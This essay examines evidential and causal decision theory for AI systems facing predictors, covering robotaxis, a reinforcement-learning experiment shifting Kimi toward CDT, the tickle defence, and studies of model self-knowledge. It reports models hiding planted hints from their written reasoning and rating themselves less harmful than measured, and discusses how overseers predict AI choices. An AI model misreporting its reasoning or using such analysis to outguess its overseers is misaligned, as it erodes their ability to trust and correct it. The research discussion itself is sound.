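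These experiments show that several models act on information about similarity even when no predictor has forecast their particular choice. They don't show that the scores justified cooperating. Two models could agree on 95% of moral questions and still choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma, so the score cannot simply replace *m* in the calculation. The experiments also don't settle whether an ideal reasoner would cooperate. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of similarity-based choice requires some EDT-style reasoning, and that a follower of CDT would defect at any level of similarity.

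### When other people learn the policy

People can also come to expect a system's behaviour without studying how it works. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tries to arrive quickly without collisions. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers do not know which it has chosen. It will probably find careful driving better, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys.

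Suppose a company puts many such cars on the road and they always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that the cars avoid risks, so they cut in front and refuse to give way. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily experiment could not detect these effects, because other drivers behaved the same way on both kinds of day.

Some people drive like this around Waymo's robotaxis. A driver called Rojas says in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* that she goes first even when a Waymo has the right of way, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". People in an experiment in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) repeatedly chose whether to yield to an autonomous car or pass it, and they passed it more often by the end. But researchers disagree about how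 common such exploitation is. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites an argument that drivers' reactions depend on their trust in the technology rather than on how the cars drive.

Only part of this behaviour is Newcomb-like. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people in a driving simulator responded differently to cars that yielded, cars that did not and cars that reacted to them. If a driver brakes because she sees the autonomous car accelerate, the car has caused her to brake. But the car cannot change the expectation she had before she reached the junction, and that expectation may determine whether she tries to go first.

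The company's position is different, because its choice of software affects what drivers will expect later. A Waymo manager told the Wall Street Journal, in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". For the company, making the cars more assertive is an ordinary causal decision about reputation, and CDT can recommend it.

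Rojas would also look like a useless predictor by the earlier measure. If she expects every Waymo to stop, her *J* among cars with the same software is 0. But she would expect something else if that software had made earlier cars drive differently. A sample of cars that all share one policy can't show whether her expectation depends on the policy, because that requires comparing different policies the cars might have had.

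### What a learning system settles on

Bell and colleagues call this kind of situation a Newcomblike decision process. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the reward and the next situation depend on the current situation and the agent's act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning its probabilities of choosing each act.

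Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem resembles the earlier case in which the predictor runs one copy of the agent. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability *p* of taking one box. As before, the best policy is always to take one box, which here earns 10. But for any given *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. They compare taking both boxes to driving in a way that lets others cut in without risk.

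They study value-based learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each act brings and increasingly favours the act with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent takes one box 90% of the time. Taking one box earns it 9 on average and taking both earns 14, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Once the agent takes one box only 10% of the time, the two acts earn 1 and 6 on average, so the agent still favours taking both. If the agent settles on a policy while continuing to try both acts, it ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

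The general theorem concerns agents whose estimates become accurate and who eventually choose only the acts with the highest estimates. If such an agent settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it still chooses is the best available, given how the environment responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. In some other problems the best policy is ratifiable, so the agent can learn it. Bell and colleagues also prove that in certain problems some agents never settle on a policy. An agent that stops exploring early could keep taking one box because it never learns what taking both would earn.

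The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts each act with fixed accuracy, including any random draw, the agent will learn from experience that taking one box tends to go with a full box. The problem can then be an ordinary Markov decision process. Bell and colleagues think their version, in which the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the draw, is more realistic for AI, since others can learn an AI system's probabilities even when its choices look random. Similarly, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that if a developer gave two copies of a system the same random draws in training, they would always act alike, and training would no longer favour defection.

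### Training Kimi against itself

Developers usually train language models with other kinds of reinforcement learning, but one common method creates the same pressure. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* applies this method to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another copy of the model given the same prompt. In one, two market stallholders choose to hold or slash their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the payoffs depend on whether the poems mention a river. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi still reliably recognised the structure.

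At each training step, the model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. Two answers that both cooperated got 1 point each, and two that both defected got 0. In the basic version, an answer that defected against one that cooperated got 2 points, and the one that cooperated lost 1.

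Suppose 90% of the answers in a very large group cooperate. A cooperating answer scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and a defecting answer scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The average across all answers is 0.9, so training favours defection. As more answers defect, the average score falls towards 0, but defecting still scores better than cooperating.

After 70 training steps, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory was correct. It chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. They also asked it 130 questions from an existing benchmark about attitudes to decision theory. Twenty-four answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. Many of these questions did not involve copies, so the training had affected more than the behaviour it rewarded.

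The researchers deliberately made the effect easy to observe, and tested only one model. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that resemble this one so closely, and they don't have a good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Commenters point out that a company can also reward a team of copies for its combined score, which would favour cooperation.

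Kimi's change of view is not evidence that CDT is correct. The training would have favoured defection whichever theory is right, because it compared each answer with others while holding their choices fixed, which is how CDT compares options. The preferences of stronger models are not good evidence for FDT either. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 attempts when the researchers asked them the same question. But one commenter suspects that models give the answer they expect the user to want, since people who ask about such an obscure subject often favour FDT.

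Kimi's stated view also depended on the question. It never agreed before training that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but after training it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. Yet when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where cooperating with a twin is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained model answered "no" all 20 times.

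## Compare what the predictor knows with what the AI system knows about itself

A copy that already knows its own probability of cooperating learns nothing about its twin from its own choice. Likewise, a follower of EDT facing a predictor should count only the correlation between prediction and choice that remains after accounting for everything else she knows. A predictor can therefore have a high *J* across many AI systems but a *J* of 0 for each system, given what that system knows.

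Suppose a company trains half of its systems with recipe A and half with recipe B, and 90% of the A systems report their mistakes but only 10% of the B systems do. An overseer who knows only which recipe each system came from predicts that every A system will report and every B system will keep quiet. She is right about 90% of the systems that report and 90% of those that keep quiet, so her *J* is 0.8. But a system that knows it came from recipe A, and knows how she makes her predictions, already knows what she predicted. Its choice gives it no more evidence about her prediction, so its own *J* is 0.

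The training recipe is what philosophers call a common cause, because it influences both the forecast of training and the system's later choice. A person's genes or upbringing might similarly influence both what other people expect of her and what she does.

### The tickle defence

A system may not know its training recipe, but according to the "tickle" defence of EDT, it may not need to, because it can observe the recipe's effect on it.

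*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* gives a numerical version of the smoking lesion problem, with a gene in place of the lesion. The gene is present in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, and nearly everyone who has it gets cancer. A man called Fred values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. EDT seems to imply that he shouldn't smoke, since his expected value is −19 if he smokes and −2 if he doesn't.

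Suppose the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and Fred notices that he has the craving. If a quarter of the people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they smoke, his expected value is −24 if he smokes and −25 if he doesn't. Since he already knows he has the craving, smoking would give him no further evidence that he has the gene, so he may as well smoke. These figures fit the original ones if 80% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers have the craving, and nobody without it has the gene.

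The craving is the "tickle". The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has something that does the same job, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out Eells's argument in terms of probabilities. Let *C* be the common cause, *A* the act and *T* a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If *C* can influence *A* only through *T*, then

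P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not *C*).

It follows that

P(*C* | *T* and *A*) = P(*C* | *T* and not *A*).

An agent who knows *T* therefore learns nothing from her act about *C* or about a prediction based on *C*. So in Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Eells assumed that the common cause does not affect the choice by changing how the agent reasons from her beliefs and desires. This is harder to assume for an AI system. Training can shape how the system reasons as well as its goals, so it would have to know both.

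### Whether deliberation removes the correlation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected that an agent may never reach the self-knowledge that Eells and Jeffrey described. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains and answers this objection.

In Skyrms's model, an agent starts undecided and repeatedly adjusts her probability of taking both boxes to favour whichever option currently looks better under EDT. At first her choice is strong evidence about the prediction, so she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of what she will do, she learns more about her own inclinations, and her choice becomes weaker evidence. By the time she is nearly certain to take one box, *J* has fallen to *s*/*L*, the two options look equally good, and she stops adjusting.

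For example, suppose *J* is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is her probability of taking both boxes, and equals 0.98 when *x* is 0.5. With the standard prizes, she stops when she is about 99.97% sure of taking one box. She ends up certain to take both only if she began more than 99.97% sure that she would. EDT and CDT would still disagree for nearly every starting value of *x*.

Huttegger replies that she has no reason to stop thinking just because the options look equally good. Her choice is still correlated with the prediction, so she still has something to learn about herself. In his model, *J* keeps shrinking towards 0 throughout deliberation, even when the options are tied. She may lean towards one box at first, but once *J* falls below *s*/*L* she starts to lean towards both, and she ends up taking both.

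This depends on reflection eventually revealing whatever connects her choice to the prediction. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for instance if she believes the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. She would then think that her choice is influenced by something other than her beliefs, desires and decision theory, and EDT might still recommend one box. For her to take both boxes, *J* has to fall below *s*/*L*, though it need not reach 0. A little self-knowledge may be enough when the prizes are similar in size, but with the standard prizes she has to remove almost all of the correlation.

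In a related objection, Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise agents who are less rational or know less about themselves. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. That is a fair aim for a philosopher, but anyone judging the decisions of actual AI systems has to ask how much those systems know about themselves.

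The defence also works less well outside Newcomb's problem. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts which of two cities a woman will be in tomorrow and waits for her there. Whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. Khan shows that the model gives no settled answer here without further, questionable assumptions about how the correlation fades.

### When the predictor runs the same weights

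Suppose an overseer instead runs an exact copy of the system on the same input, with the same random draws, until the copy decides. Partway through deliberating, the system notices that it is leaning towards taking both boxes. The copy leaned the same way at the same point, but if the system later changes its mind, the copy did too. The system therefore can't be sure from its current leaning what the copy finally chose.

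Huttegger assumes in his model that a correlation that vanishes during deliberation does not come back. If the system faces an exact copy of itself, the correlation could come back whenever the system reconsiders. Jeffrey might have disagreed, because he applied his version of the defence to two prisoners facing the same dilemma. He held that once one of them knows his own decision, he knows nearly as much about the other's choice as he will after acting. But a system facing its copy gets this knowledge only by deciding, so it can't use the knowledge to make the decision.

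FDT also distinguishes a copy from a forecast based on the recipe, because only the copy contains the system's own reasoning.

Eric Cavalcanti, in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that a Newcomb problem can exist only if the agent lacks information about the causes of the prediction. An agent with this information could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor could not be reliable. A simple program could do this, so the argument doesn't depend on free will. Cavalcanti adds that an AI system with access to all the relevant parts of its own algorithm would know what the predictor expected, and so would never face a Newcomb problem.

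However, access to the algorithm may not be enough, because a model that could read its own weights would still have to work out what they lead it to do. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, points out that a system may know its algorithm and inputs exactly and still be able to find the output only by doing the computation. An overseer who has already run a copy of the system to the end knows something that the system cannot know until it decides.

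Cavalcanti suspects that real Newcomb problems would involve information that nobody could obtain even in principle, and proposes an example from quantum physics. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper reply that such quantum experiments are not Newcomb problems. An overseer with a finished copy of the AI system is a simpler case, because the system only has to be unable to get the missing information while it deliberates.

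### How much more the predictor has to know

Hoang calculates how much the predictor's extra information must add before an agent should take one box. He separates the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and assumes that:

- the agent is not certain which option she will choose;
- she believes that the predictor reasons by the laws of probability from the same starting beliefs as hers, and has all her data and perhaps more;
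- the predictor arrives at a probability ω that she will take one box, and then fills the opaque box with probability ω.

Let *p* be the agent's own probability that she will take one box, and let σ be the standard deviation of ω as she sees it. σ is large if she thinks the predictor's data could move ω far from *p*. Since she trusts a predictor who knows everything she does, her expected value of ω is *p*. Hoang shows that if she takes one box, her probability that the million is there rises to *p* + σ²/*p*, and if she takes both it falls to *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*). The difference between these is *J*, so she should prefer one box when

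*s*/*L* ≤ σ² / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The right-hand side has the same form as the earlier formula for a predictor who runs one copy of each system, but the variance now comes from one agent's uncertainty about what the predictor has found out about her instead of from differences between systems.

Suppose an AI system gives itself a 50% chance of taking one box. The table shows *J* for four beliefs about what the predictor has learned from its data. In the last three rows, the system thinks the two values are equally likely.

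| Predictor's probability of one box | σ | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 45% or 55% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the predictor's data barely change her estimate, but *J* is still ten times the standard threshold. If the small prize is worth half the large one, σ must be at least 0.354, and only the last row meets that requirement.

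If a developer forecasts a system's behaviour from a published description of its training, and the system has read the same description, σ is 0 even if the forecast is excellent. Private test results could raise σ a lot. But a developer and a system usually each know things that the other doesn't. The developer may have thousands of test results that the system has never seen, while the system has an input that the developer could not foresee. Hoang expects that in such cases taking one box still looks better the more the predictor knows, but he hasn't proved it.

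### What models know about themselves

Whether the tickle defence can help an AI system depends on how well it knows its own inclinations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. One test measured, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disputed it. The table gives the average correlations between the predicted and measured rates.

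| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's own answer, given its record in other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| Another model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Model's own answer, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

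Models seem to describe AI assistants in general when asked about themselves. Given only a description of the situation, they also put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their behaviour before fine-tuning.

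An overseer with test results may therefore know more about a model's general tendencies than the model does. Huttegger concedes that the tickle defence can fail in this situation.

But a system making one decision only needs to know which way it is leaning now, not how often it does something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this may be easier to know, because the computation that produces an answer contains information about that answer, while no single computation contains the overall rate.

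Several experiments support this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers to particular prompts. The models predicted these features better than other models trained to do the same. In another experiment it describes, researchers used fine-tuning to give models random preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of an option. When the models later reported these weights, their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that governed their choices. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights, so the reports were not based on common sense alone. However, the fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they could then recall without observing their own decision-making.

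*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when those models were stronger. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over such advantages, in which some researchers attribute the results on self-prediction to similarity, because models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. If they are right, a predictor with access to a closely related model might predict the system's behaviour nearly as well as the system itself can.

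Models' self-descriptions can also reflect large changes in their character. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. This caused emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

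The self-ratings were less reliable after the second round of fine-tuning. Among the trivia models, average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the measured score used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, the models, especially the smaller ones, remained more harmful than their self-ratings suggested.

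A model can also miss the cause of a particular choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. If a hint can change a model's choice without the model noticing, Eells's assumption fails for that choice. A predictor who knew about the hint could then have evidence that the model lacked.

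### What people believe about predictors

Under EDT, a choice depends on what the agent believes about the predictor, and this belief may be wrong. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested how people respond to a supposed AI predictor in four experiments with 1,305 participants. The main task was Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $3. The researchers gave participants no information about the AI's accuracy, and no AI actually made a prediction.

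In the first experiment, 41% of participants took one box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% took one box with an AI and 15.3% with a random generator. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a "predictive authority". That figure probably overstates the AI's influence, since some people took one box even when nobody was predicting their choice. The AI raised the share who took one box by 15 to 30 percentage points.

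In a third experiment, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, people also made the equivalent of the one-box choice when a human expert had predicted them. They did so in 36.6% of cases, compared with 26.7% when the predictor was an AI.

The participants' beliefs about accuracy do not seem to explain their choices. With these prizes, taking one box is better under EDT only if the predictor is right more than 66.7% of the time. In the second experiment, participants who faced an AI estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. Naito and Shirado think that people who took one box felt they had to do what they imagined the AI had predicted.

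In the fourth experiment, participants played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. In this group, the share who took one box fell from about half in the first round to 30.6% in the last, although taking one box had never earned them anything. Naito and Shirado point out that this is still twice the 15.3% who took one box with the random generator. But that figure comes from a separate experiment with a single round, and 26% took one box with the random wheel in the first experiment, so the lasting effect may be smaller than it looks. As people adapted, the AI's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although it made the same prediction every time and its *J* was 0 throughout.

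### What a model should conclude from poor forecasts

These participants tended to trust a predictor that did not exist. A model that has read about developers' poor forecasts could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a good predictor. The experts who made those forecasts had not run the models, so their record is little evidence of how well an overseer can predict this model after testing it on the same kind of task.

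The model also cannot have learned everything its developers know about it. They finish testing it after collecting its training data, so that data will usually lack the test results. By Hoang's reasoning, this makes σ larger. If the model decides that nobody can predict it and therefore always takes the small prize, a developer could discover this by running it, without forecasting anything about its training.

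The model should therefore consider how a particular overseer might have made her prediction. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that she relied on a forecast that adds nothing to what the model already knows, and a 10% chance that she ran a copy of the model in nearly the same situation, which would give her a *J* of 0.8. Averaging as before gives a *J* of 0.08, so EDT recommends giving up the small prize if it is worth less than 8% of the large one.
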